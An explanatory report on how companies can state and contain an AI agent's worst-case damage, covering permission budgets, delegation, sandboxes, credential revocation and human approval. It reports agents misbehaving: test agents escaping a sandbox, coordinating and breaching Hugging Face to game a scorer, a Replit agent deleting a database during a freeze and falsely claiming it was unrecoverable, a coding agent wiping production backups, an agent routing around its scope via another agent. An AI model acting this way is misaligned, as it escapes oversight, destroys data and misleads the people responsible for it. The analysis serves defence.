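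Here $p_i$ is the agent, $R(S(p_i))$ is the set of resources within its scope, and $\text{blast}(r)$ is the weight of resource $r$. The ceiling is $\beta_{\max}$, and $\beta_{\text{consumed}}$ is how much of it the agent has used. The maximal blast radius is therefore the set of resources that the agent has permission to use and whose weight fits within the unused part of the ceiling.

Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 0.40 and has used 0.25. It can now use only resources with a weight of 0.15 or less. In Muruaga's illustrative weights, a calendar entry scores 0.14, so the agent can still change one, but it would then have 0.01 left and could do almost nothing else. A shared team document scores 0.40. The agent could have opened it at the start of the session but can't now. It could never have used a customer's personal record, which scores 0.72. A gateway outside the model keeps the count,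 so the agent can't reset it.

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and a reviewer needs to know that this can't create extra power. Muruaga proves that it can't if the gateway enforces three rules:

- The sub-agent's scope includes only resources that were in its parent's scope.
- Its ceiling is no higher than its parent's.
- It starts with everything its parent has used already counted against it.

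The sub-agent then has no more budget left than its parent had, so any resource that fits its budget would also have fit its parent's. The same is true if the sub-agent delegates again. By default, each delegation also cuts the ceiling to 70 per cent of its previous level. The agent with a ceiling of 0.40 would pass on a ceiling of 0.28 and, with 0.25 already used, the sub-agent would have only 0.03 left.

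The proof covers one chain of delegation at a time. If a company leaves the ceiling at 0.40 and the agent starts ten sub-agents, each might be allowed 0.15, for a total of 1.5, unless the gateway counts their usage together.

### How good the weights are

Muruaga's default weight for a resource is 0.4 times its scope, plus 0.4 times its irreversibility, plus 0.2 times its sensitivity. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and scope reflects how many people and systems the resource affects. The shared document has a scope of 0.4, an irreversibility of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.6, so its weight is 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12, or 0.40. Companies can take the factors from records they already keep, such as data classifications and analyses of what an outage would cost.

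The proof requires only that everyone in the chain uses the same weights and that ceilings never rise, so it holds even when the weights are wrong. If a clerk pastes 3,000 suppliers' bank details into a calendar entry, the entry keeps its weight of 0.14, and an agent with 0.15 left can open it. The budget also has no unit, so a finance director can't compare a ceiling of 0.40 with the board's tolerance of £100,000, and the company still needs a separate limit in pounds.

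Muruaga tested the delegation rules in 99 made-up scenarios, and all came out as predicted. Most of the evaluation concerns another part of the design, a list of actions that an agent may not combine in one session, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. In 544 data-theft cases from a public benchmark, the full list blocked every attack. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, 39.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

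The list did much less against another 510 attacks that caused harm directly, of which 60.4 per cent still succeeded. Each attack needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. The invoice agent's renewal of the document-signing subscription is the same kind of mistake, since it takes one permitted payment.

A further test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's command straight after the agent's first legitimate action, so it didn't matter how well the model resisted manipulation. Without the controls, data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of work, and with them it never did. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent. Across 609 combinations of a task and an attack, 18 attacks got through. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as one the task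 required, and in the other four, nobody had forbidden the agent to read and then delete.

The controls also blocked some legitimate tasks. Agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks under the strictest settings, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. An agent that read data in one session and sent it in the next evaded the list, much as it would evade Meta's Rule of Two. All of these results come from synthetic tests, not from a company's live systems.

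Other researchers have found that such guarantees depend just as heavily on the rules people write. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attach to each piece of data a record of where it may go. Anything the agent makes from several pieces may go only where all of those pieces may go, so a summary of a confidential file is as restricted as the file. In their tests, the software blocked every attack when experts wrote the rules, but only 27.3 per cent with naive rules.

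### Powers that are far apart

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, uses "blast radius" for the distance between two actions. The company draws itself as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams, and individual resources at the bottom. For two actions on different resources, it finds the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is $D$ levels below the top, the distance is

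$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $F$ runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Each step up the tree multiplies the structural part of the distance by four.

In Parisel's example, one agent can write audit evidence in the compliance department and read the legal department's files on litigation. Only the company as a whole contains both, so $D$ is 0 and the structural part of the distance between them is ½. The resources are sensitive, with an $F$ of 1.75, which raises the distance to 0.875. The company allows at most 0.5, so it would have to split the agent's job. Two equally sensitive resources in different finance teams would be only about 0.055 apart.

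A list of permissions would show two separate entries, and each might look reasonable to the manager who granted it. The distance between them shows that anyone who takes over this agent can get into two largely unrelated parts of the company.

Parisel's model also finds risky pairs of agents. Suppose one agent requests the release of a restricted resource and writes the supporting evidence, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides. The permissions look properly separated, because the first agent can't approve its own request and the second can't use what it releases. But the first agent can influence the decision through the evidence it writes. Each agent is individually well within the limit of 0.5, but the model flags the pair. It also flags an agent that can approve another agent's access to something and influence what that agent does with it.

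The measure assigns zero distance between reading a database and deleting it, because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel acknowledges this limitation, and also that the labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss. If the invoices and the payment system both belong to the finance department, the invoice agent could never score above 0.0625, even with no cap on its payments. The paper contains a worked example but no trial at a real company. The measure could help an architect decide which agents to split up, but it can't give a risk manager a maximum loss.

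### An upgrade to an approved agent

Anthropic's incident-response agent shows that a careful review can miss something that no permission list would reveal. When a system fails, an engineer has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and keep a record while looking for the cause. The agent did most of this through Slack, the company's chat system, and the production logs it read contained no personal data.

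As Clinton tells it, the agent did well on all four of the security team's questions. It read only the company's internal logs and messages, so an attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account. It could write new documents and chat messages, but it couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The security team could monitor every action. The worst case the reviewers identified was therefore a few log lines in a restricted channel.

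The upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 changed none of this. Soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of a fault while the engineer was still on the way. In its recorded reasoning, it noted that it had done what it was asked to do, then considered fixing the problem itself. It had no access to the code, but another Anthropic agent did and took requests over Slack, so the first agent asked it to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. The team later worked out what had happened from the logs.

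The agent could already send Slack messages before the upgrade, and a message to an agent that writes code works much like a command. The reviewers had listed the permissions correctly but hadn't considered everything that might act on a message. Parisel's model might have caught this, because it treats any channel between two agents as a way for each to influence the other, and flags the pair if their powers differ enough.

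Because of the human review, the agent's maximum completed effect, in OpenAI's terms, was a proposed code change. Clinton's revised worst case, a change that contains a log line, seems too mild. An engineer could approve a faulty fix during an outage and cause a second one. Code review makes that less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage as a payment cap does.

Anthropic has since made this kind of request between agents a regular part of its incident response, with people monitoring it. This is reasonable, but it amounts to approving a different agent from the one the security team first reviewed.

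An approval should therefore name the configuration it covers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a sample safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It defines a coding agent's configuration as its model version, surrounding software and permissions. The argument has to cover every configuration the company uses over three months. Under that rule, the move to Opus 4.5 would have needed its own justification.

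Even leading developers leave these details out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the model or also everything the company had built around it, and they couldn't find which tools the model could use or how much autonomy it had. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included economic damage of more than $1 billion. The sample safety case for the coding agent sets its limit for financial loss at $10 million, a hundred times lower. Two teams could therefore both report that severe harm was very unlikely and mean different things.

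A new tool can change an approved agent as much as a new model can. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) studies skills, which are add-ons that give a coding agent new abilities. Installed skills all work in the same session, so the agent has all their abilities at once. Adding a tool to an agent that already has 20 creates 20 new pairs, none of which the original review covered.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that vetting each skill separately can't expose dangers that arise only when skills are combined. Its argument concerns the sequences in which an agent could use its capabilities. A skill with four capabilities allows 64 sequences if the agent uses each capability at most once. Two such skills with no capabilities in common allow 128 sequences when reviewed separately, but 109,600 when an agent has both. Most of the additional sequences will be harmless or pointless, but a reviewer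 who vetted the skills one at a time hasn't looked at any of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Anthropic's agent went beyond what its reviewers expected but stayed within the limits they had set. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through theirs. The company was testing how well several models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their maximum capability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". It allowed network access only for installing software, through an internal service. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately from one another.

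Neither boundary held. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own commands on its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

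A reviewer would have found the motive hard to guess, because a test agent had nothing to gain by breaking into another company. Some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the correct answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

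OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but its tests missed the flaws that the agents found. This is a problem for the advice to rely on limits outside the agent, because the sandbox was one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, published two months earlier, cites a different OpenAI sandbox, used for its coding agent, as an example of a limit that guarantees bounded damage. A sandbox guarantees this only if it has no flaw that the agent can find.

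But the risk may have been knowable before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. In early July the company closed the security gaps it knew about and restarted the tests, but the people leading that work didn't know the agents had been communicating. The test environment had therefore been wrongly described as isolated for about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. At least part of the failure was that nobody corrected the limit after agents had crossed it.

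The episode doesn't show how often ordinary agents break out, because OpenAI had told these models to find and exploit weaknesses. In later tests, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made them more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They didn't examine the earlier incidents or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

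The episode is a reason not to work out the worst case one agent at a time. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

### What a company can put a figure on

A company can state a maximum for some kinds of harm with fair confidence, but can barely do so for others. The table shows the figures for the invoice agent.

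| | What the company can state | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A list of everything the agent's credentials allow | A credential nobody recorded |
| Spending | £50,000 a day | Another way to pay, or a flaw in the payment system |
| Destinations | The approved addresses | An approved service that can pass data on |
| Disclosed data | At most 3,000 suppliers' bank details | Nothing limits what people do with the details afterwards |
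| Combined tools | The combinations that the gateway forbids | A harmful combination that nobody thought of |
| Other agents | The agents it can contact, if the company runs them all | An agent that belongs to someone else |
| Unknown flaws | Nothing | – |

For the first three, a system outside the agent can check each request against a list or a total.

A company can limit how many records an agent can read, but not the harm if those records leak. Criminals might never use the 3,000 suppliers' bank details, or they might use them for years to send convincing false invoices. So the company should state the number of records and admit that it can't put a maximum on the harm.

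Combinations of tools are easier to limit if the company groups what the tools can do into a few broad categories. *When Safe Skills Collide* reduces everything a skill can do to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and lists ten forbidden patterns. Eight capabilities make only 256 possible sets, so a computer can check them all instantly. But the check covers only the ten listed patterns, and the paper does not claim that a skill that passes is safe in general. Broad categories also block useful work, because a rule against reading files and then using the network would stop an agent from sending a legitimate report as well as from stealing data.

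Other agents make the worst case harder to state. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden result alone, may reach it together. Its smallest example has three capabilities, and the first two together produce the third, which is forbidden. If one agent has the first capability and another has the second, each passes its own review. Improving the design of either agent doesn't help, because neither has a fault.

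The company could check all its agents as one system, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, but this works only for agents it controls. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a case in which several agents assemble a harmful program from harmless pieces. Each agent's monitor checks only that agent's piece. A monitor with access to everything would cover the whole program, but in practice the agents may belong to different companies with separate safeguards. If the invoice agent began negotiating with suppliers' agents, nobody could state the worst case for the group, though the accounts department could still state the most that its own payment system would pay out.

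Unknown flaws affect every row of the table, since software enforces the payment cap too. The company can reduce this risk by not depending on a single piece of software. The invoice agent could pay from a separate bank account with no overdraft. Each morning, a person would check the previous day's payments and then top the account up to £50,000. To lose more than that before the next check, the agent would have to defeat the bank's systems as well as the company's, or find a way into the main account.

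Tighter limits make an agent less useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* therefore recommends the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job. For an agent with a broad job, even those limits may leave a worst case that nobody would accept. The company will then refuse approval even though it has stated the worst case.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

A record of good behaviour can't settle it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives the chance of at least one harmful action as

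$$1 - (1 - h)^T$$

where $h$ is the chance of harm at each step and $T$ is the number of steps before someone reviews the work. If $h$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 10,000. Harmful actions are too rare for anyone to know $h$ well, and attackers keep trying to raise it.

Safety cases also aim for probabilities too small to confirm by observation. In the sample case for the coding agent, the claimed chance that human malice will lead to unacceptable harm is less than 1 in 20,000. To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, a company would need about 60,000 three-month deployments without such harm.

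It is more practical to test the stated maximum. Before launch, the company would record the figure, give independent testers the agent's credentials and tools, and offer them a reward for exceeding it. The testers would send the agent's commands themselves, as in the architect's test of the invoice agent. They should also be free to message any other agent that this one can reach. If they move £50,001 in a day, the stated maximum is wrong. If they fail, the maximum is still unproven, because more capable attackers might exceed it. OpenAI's sandbox had also passed its tests. The testers should therefore use the strongest AI models available and repeat the test when stronger ones appear.

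Another test would show whether a limit still holds after a model upgrade. Anthropic could replay past incidents, including some in which the engineer never arrives, to a new model in a copy of its systems, and record every tool, agent or destination the model uses for the first time. New behaviour would prove the critics right only if it took the damage past the stated maximum, especially if this happened upgrade after upgrade.

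Weights like Muruaga's need their own check. Two teams could independently score the same 100 resources, then compare which ones an agent with a ceiling of 0.40 could use. If the lists differ widely, the guarantee depends mostly on who did the scoring.

Companies could also record the maximum damage they stated for each approved agent and compare it with what later happened, including near misses. Insurers would be well placed to collect these comparisons from many customers. After a few hundred agents, they might find that spending limits almost always held but estimates of leaked data were often too low. A reviewer could then accept a stated maximum for money but reject one for customer records.

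## Can an agent be stopped before the damage spreads?

Testers who try to exceed an agent's stated maximum damage learn how much harm it could do. Reviewers also ask how fast the agent could do that harm, because a company that stops it early may lose far less than the maximum.

### From speed to damage

Suppose an agent that answers suppliers' questions reads a malicious email and starts leaking 30 records a minute. Someone notices and stops the agent after 10 minutes, when 300 records have leaked. But the attacker has copied the agent's credential, which stays valid for another 60 minutes, and keeps taking records at the same rate. The company loses 2,100 records in total. If the credential had expired 5 minutes after the agent was stopped, the company would have lost 450.

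In general, the loss is

$$L = \min\{C,\; r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{end}})\}$$

where $r$ is the rate of damage and $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until someone notices. The further time until nobody can use the agent's access is $t_{\text{end}}$, and $C$ is everything the agent can reach.

The formula shows which delay is worth shortening. Noticing the leak in 5 minutes instead of 10 would save 150 records, while cutting the credential's remaining life from 60 minutes to 5 saves 1,650. (Sixty minutes is the worst case for a credential that lasts an hour. If the leak comes to light at a random point in that hour, the credential has 30 minutes left on average, and the average loss is 1,200 records.)

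The limit $C$ matters more for a fast agent. Suppose the agent can reach 3,000 records. At 30 a minute, a leak takes 100 minutes to expose them all, so a company that responds in 10 minutes can protect most of them. At 3,000 a minute, the leak exposes them all in the first minute, and responding in 10 minutes protects no more records than responding the next day. An agent that can do all its damage in a single action, such as deleting a database, leaves no time to respond, so the reviewer has to rely on limiting what it can touch.

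A company can also limit how fast an agent works. If the supplier database gives the invoice agent at most 20 records an hour, a leak that nobody notices during an eight-hour day exposes 160 suppliers' bank details instead of 3,000. The agent pays about 30 invoices a day, so the limit would rarely delay its work. The payment cap also works without a quick response. The agent could make ten wrong payments of £5,000 within seconds, but the payment system would refuse the eleventh.

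### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

In the example, stopping the agent didn't end the leak, because the attacker no longer needed the agent. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations, and wants security teams to be able to do both. A token that the agent has passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops.

Revocation alone can also fail, because it doesn't stop work already under way. If the invoice agent has just sent the bank a batch of payments, the bank may process them even though the agent can no longer log in. A second agent that took on part of the job may also keep working with its own credential.

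Companies often use a credential broker, a service that issues short-lived credentials on request. Responders can tell the broker to stop issuing them, but OpenAI warns that earlier tokens stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them. Some systems would accept a token even after the broker had cancelled it, because they check only its signature and expiry time. Short lifetimes limit this problem, but only if someone tells the broker to stop issuing credentials, since an agent with five-minute credentials could otherwise get a new one every five minutes and the leak would continue.

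Companies also forget to revoke agents' credentials. Cequence, a security company, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. They report that organisations had paused or abandoned 31 per cent of their agent pilots, and that many of those pilots left working credentials behind. Nobody is likely to be watching a cancelled project's account, so an attacker who finds it may be able to use it for a long time.

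People are slower to stop an agent when other work has to stop with it. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares shutting down every agent over one that misbehaves to closing an assembly plant over one faulty machine. He says that, more often than not, a rogue agent is just stuck in a loop that wastes money. JetStream sells a product that isolates single agents, but the concern is reasonable. A manager who can only halt every agent in the company will want to be sure that a shutdown is necessary, and the damage grows in the meantime.

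Clinton describes three levels of shutdown in Claude Cowork. One setting disconnects every user's agent from the company's systems, even in sessions already in progress. An administrator can instead remove access from one group of users, or block changes to only one connected system. Clinton advises companies to map out all three before an incident. OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority that will contain the problem, then check that any work the agent handed off has also stopped.

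### Containment without waiting for a person

A person who gets an alert has to read it, decide whether it is real and find the switch that stops the agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes 2026 guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute on automating more of this work. They propose that companies track "attack surface minutes", or how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it.

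This measure counts time from when the weakness appears, even if no one has attacked yet. If the supplier agent had held too much access for six weeks before the malicious email arrived, the company would count those six weeks plus the 70 minutes of the leak. A company can therefore improve its score by removing unnecessary access as well as by reacting quickly. Help Net Security points out that agents act in milliseconds, so even a good score, measured in minutes, leaves an agent plenty of time to do damage.

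When something goes wrong, the guidance calls for containment on four layers at once:

- Identity: revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
- Network: block outbound traffic.
- Tools: disable the agent's tools and freeze its state.
- Data: restrict access to data and record more detail in the logs.

Acting on all four makes sense because each covers a gap in the others. If the supplier agent's records leave through the company's own network, blocking outbound traffic ends the leak at 300 records, even if the credential still works. If the attacker is using a copy of the credential from outside that network, the block may do nothing, and the company must rely on revoking the credential or on the restrictions on the data.

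Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for human confirmation. Suppose a breaker trips when the supplier agent reads 100 records within 10 minutes. If the agent read 30 a minute, the breaker would trip after little more than three minutes, well before anyone noticed. But an attacker who took 9 records a minute would never trip it and could take all 3,000 in about five and a half hours, so the company also needs a daily limit.

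Choosing thresholds takes time. Under the guidance, teams should collect at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before they tune their detection rules, and should start with the riskiest agents. Those agents are running throughout that month, as Help Net Security notes. A staged rollout helps because the invoice agent's six weeks on drafts would be long enough to collect the data. The data would show which invoices and suppliers the agent normally reads, but not how it behaves when it makes payments. Fixed rules don't need this data-collection period. The most important one, according to the guidance, is to refuse every tool call unless a policy expressly allows it.

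Automatic responses can also cause harm. A breaker might suspend an agent halfway through moving records from one system to another, or an attacker might trip it to delay a company's payments. According to AWS's *Agentic security*, some behaviour calls for immediate containment and some for human judgement. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to actions that a company has approved in advance and whose effects are well bounded, and would leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Suspending one agent that only reads supplier records easily meets those conditions, unlike shutting down the whole payment system.

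### How long companies take

To argue that companies aren't ready for agents, Clinton cites a figure for human insiders. *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a Ponemon Institute study of 354 organisations that had suffered insider incidents, reports that containing an incident took an average of 67 days in 2025, down from 81 the year before. At 30 records a minute, a leak that lasted 67 days would expose 2.9 million records.

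That comparison is too harsh. Careless employees caused 53 per cent of the incidents, and the figures also include malicious staff and outsiders who used stolen credentials. A company may take weeks to find out what a dishonest employee copied and whether anyone else was involved, but it can cancel an agent's credential without an interview or a disciplinary hearing. The 67 days show that organisations are slow to deal with misuse of legitimate access, but they don't measure how long it takes to switch off a program.

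Three more recent surveys covered agents directly. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers 306 chief information security officers and other security executives in six countries. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports response times from the second survey, by Cequence and EMA. IT Brew cites the third, by WanAware, a monitoring software vendor.

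| Survey | Task | Within minutes | Within hours | Slower or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Revoke a rogue agent's access | 26% | 55% | 5% can't identify or stop one |
| Cequence and EMA | Detect and contain an action outside the agent's job | 32.2% | Nearly 55% | 8% at a scheduled review, 4% only after measurable harm |
| WanAware | Measure a rogue agent's impact | 26% | – | – |

The two surveys measure different things, so their matching figures of 26 per cent don't confirm each other. A company might revoke an agent's access within a minute and then spend a week working out which records the agent had leaked. In WanAware's survey, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find and remove rogue agents, far more than could quickly measure the harm. Insurers, regulators and affected customers will want to know the extent of that harm.

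All three sponsors sell products that would improve these numbers, so they have a reason to publish discouraging results. The respondents, however, may have been too optimistic. In the Cequence survey, 94 per cent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent restricted agents to the minimum. People who overestimate how well they have limited their agents may also overestimate how fast they could stop one.

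Okta found that half of organisations with "advanced" controls could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and none was unable to find and stop one. Among organisations with the least developed controls, 18 per cent were unable to. This is weaker evidence for buying better controls than it looks, because Okta's definition of "advanced" already includes automated, real-time access controls, which is nearly the same as being able to revoke access quickly.

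Noticing the problem may take longer than fixing it. The software company Monte Carlo found that people who build agents were more likely to learn of a failure from a customer's complaint (52 per cent) or through manual work by engineers (42 per cent) than from automatic detection. Leaders can intervene only once they know there is a problem. Although 82 per cent of senior leaders said they had clear authority to intervene, half of those leaders had already discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about.

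A reviewer can ask for measured times instead of estimates. OpenAI recommends that companies run response drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data. The team could plant 50 fake supplier records and have the agent's account send them to an address the company owns, without telling the security team. They would record when someone noticed, when the agent stopped and when the last of its credentials stopped working, then use those times in the formula.

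### Nine seconds, two hours

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database anyway (quoted in The Stack, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

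No published account says how long the deletion took, but the aftermath shows that an agent's false report can also delay recovery. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, and he seems to have believed it. According to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, the agent was wrong, and The Stack found that Replit's own introductory guide explained how to restore an earlier version, including the database. Responders should assess the damage from the affected system's logs and backups rather than from the account of the agent that caused it.

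In a similar case in 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. It also deleted the backups stored with the database. PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that this took a single command and nine seconds. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment on 24 April and used a token that could do far more than the task required.

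None of the response times in the surveys would have helped PocketOS. The agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so even revoking its token after one minute would have been too late. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, so nearly all the harm came from the time it took to recover. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually got its data back. It also advises caution about the details, because part of the account came from the agent's own explanation.

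Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. This would have protected the backups at PocketOS, though it would not have prevented the deletion. Only 30 per cent of organisations in a study reported by the Australian news agency AAP had robust, tested ways to reverse an agent's harmful actions.

Attackers use agents too, and another 2026 case shows how quickly one can work. CodeWall, a security start-up, set an agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform that staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use to search documents and discuss client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* states that the agent began without a password or inside knowledge and had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. The agent gained this access on 28 February, CodeWall emailed McKinsey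 on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the holes on 2 March.

McKinsey reacted quickly once it knew, but the timeline gives no sign that it had noticed the intrusion on its own. An attacker who hadn't alerted the company would have had longer. The database also held the instructions that govern how Lilli answers, so an intruder could have changed the advice consultants received. CodeWall believes such a change would have left no trace in the logs.

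The extent of the exposure is less certain. CodeWall counts 46.5 million chat messages within the agent's reach, but says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws. An outside commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), finds the flaw credible but the full scope not fully supported by evidence. A summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) states that no client data was compromised. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so a dramatic result is good publicity. Lilli itself took no harmful action, so the case is evidence about the speed of attackers rather than about the agents that companies approve.

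### When one agent sets off another

The formula assumes that a single agent does the damage at a steady rate. If agents pass a mistake or a malicious instruction to one another, the rate grows. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping any one of them would have achieved little.

Suppose each affected agent sends a bad instruction to four others, and half of those act on it and pass it on. Each agent then affects two more, on average. If every round takes a minute, there are 3 affected agents after one minute, 63 after five and 2,047 after ten. At that rate, all the agents in a company with 200 of them would be affected within about seven minutes. In reality the spread would slow before then, because agents would increasingly contact others that already had the instruction.

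Now suppose that a check at each handover blocks three-quarters of the instructions that would otherwise have worked. Each affected agent then affects only half an agent on average, and the expected total, including the first, is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2$$

The check misses one bad instruction in four, but the spread still dies out because each agent affects fewer than one other on average. The check would work less well if every agent and every check used the same model, since an instruction that worked on one might work on all of them. Trout and colleagues found that three companies supply the models behind most agents, so agents and checks could easily end up sharing a model.

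OpenAI recommends enforceable limits on delegation for the same reason. If the company's systems let an instruction be handed over at most twice, the spread in the first example stops at seven agents, even without content checks. The limit would also block legitimate work that needs a longer chain.

Human review of code before it reaches production can work as a barrier even when nobody expects agents to cooperate. Anthropic's incident-response agent, for example, asked a second agent for a code fix. Clinton had expected monitoring to reveal anything unusual within minutes, but the team only worked out the agent's reasoning afterwards. Human review stood between the second agent and the production system, so it didn't depend on anyone noticing the request.

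Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet Federal recommends splitting a job among several agents and giving each only the privileges it needs for its part, according to MeriTalk (2026). This limits what a single compromised agent can do, but it creates more handovers that the company has to be able to trace. In the Cequence survey, 46 per cent of respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, so they would struggle to find out which other agents it had contacted.

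### Whether a person should approve every action

The code review at Anthropic worked because the change had to wait for a person. Some officials want people involved in everything an agent does. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for IT programmes at the Department of Agriculture, doubted agencies could sustain this, given staff cuts and limited support from contractors.

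Rojas would let agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. He told the same audience that he wouldn't want an agent to have his own privileges, and that today's models are not mature enough for that without careful risk management. In its account, MeriTalk doesn't specify which actions either official had in mind, and they may disagree less about letting an agent delete a database than about letting it summarise a report.

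Their proposals do differ in timing. An agent that needs approval waits for it, so it doesn't matter that it works a thousand times faster than the approver, whereas a monitored agent keeps working while a person reads the alert. No one monitoring the agent could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS. An approval step could have prevented the deletion if the approver had understood that the storage held live data.

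Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a start-up that evaluates AI safety, told IT Brew that agents' reasoning and messages are becoming harder to monitor, and that the logs can be used to attack the AI monitors that read them. A team that relies on monitoring therefore needs limits that still hold if the monitor fails.

The main argument against requiring human approval for every action is the time it takes. If an agent performs 600 actions a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all would take 20 hours, the working day of nearly three people. A single reviewer would have less than a minute for each action and would start approving by habit. Users of Anthropic's coding agent grew less attentive in much the same way.

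A reviewer's habit of approving requests is most dangerous when harmful ones are rare. If one request in 3,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 600 a day sees one every five days, after approving thousands of harmless requests that looked much the same. If the reviewer approves the harmful one too, the company will have a record of human approval, which could lead an auditor to overestimate the control.

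Phogat's rule therefore works best for a short list of actions. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the system's confidence, and let low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. If 30 of the agent's 600 daily actions are hard to reverse, checking them carefully takes an hour. The company can leave the other 570 to automatic limits and monitoring, as Rojas suggests, if it can undo them.

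To draw up the list, the company can compare how fast each action does harm with the response times from its own drill. If the team needs 40 minutes to notice and stop a problem, any action that could do unacceptable damage sooner needs prior approval or a hard limit. Sending a supplier's bank details to a new address and deleting a backup would both be on the list. Recategorizing an invoice would not, because a clerk can change it back the next morning.

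## What happens when approval is withheld?

A company has good reason to keep an agent out of production until it has worked out which of the agent's actions need prior approval, but many companies launch anyway. Help Net Security reports that in a 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Seventy per cent now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

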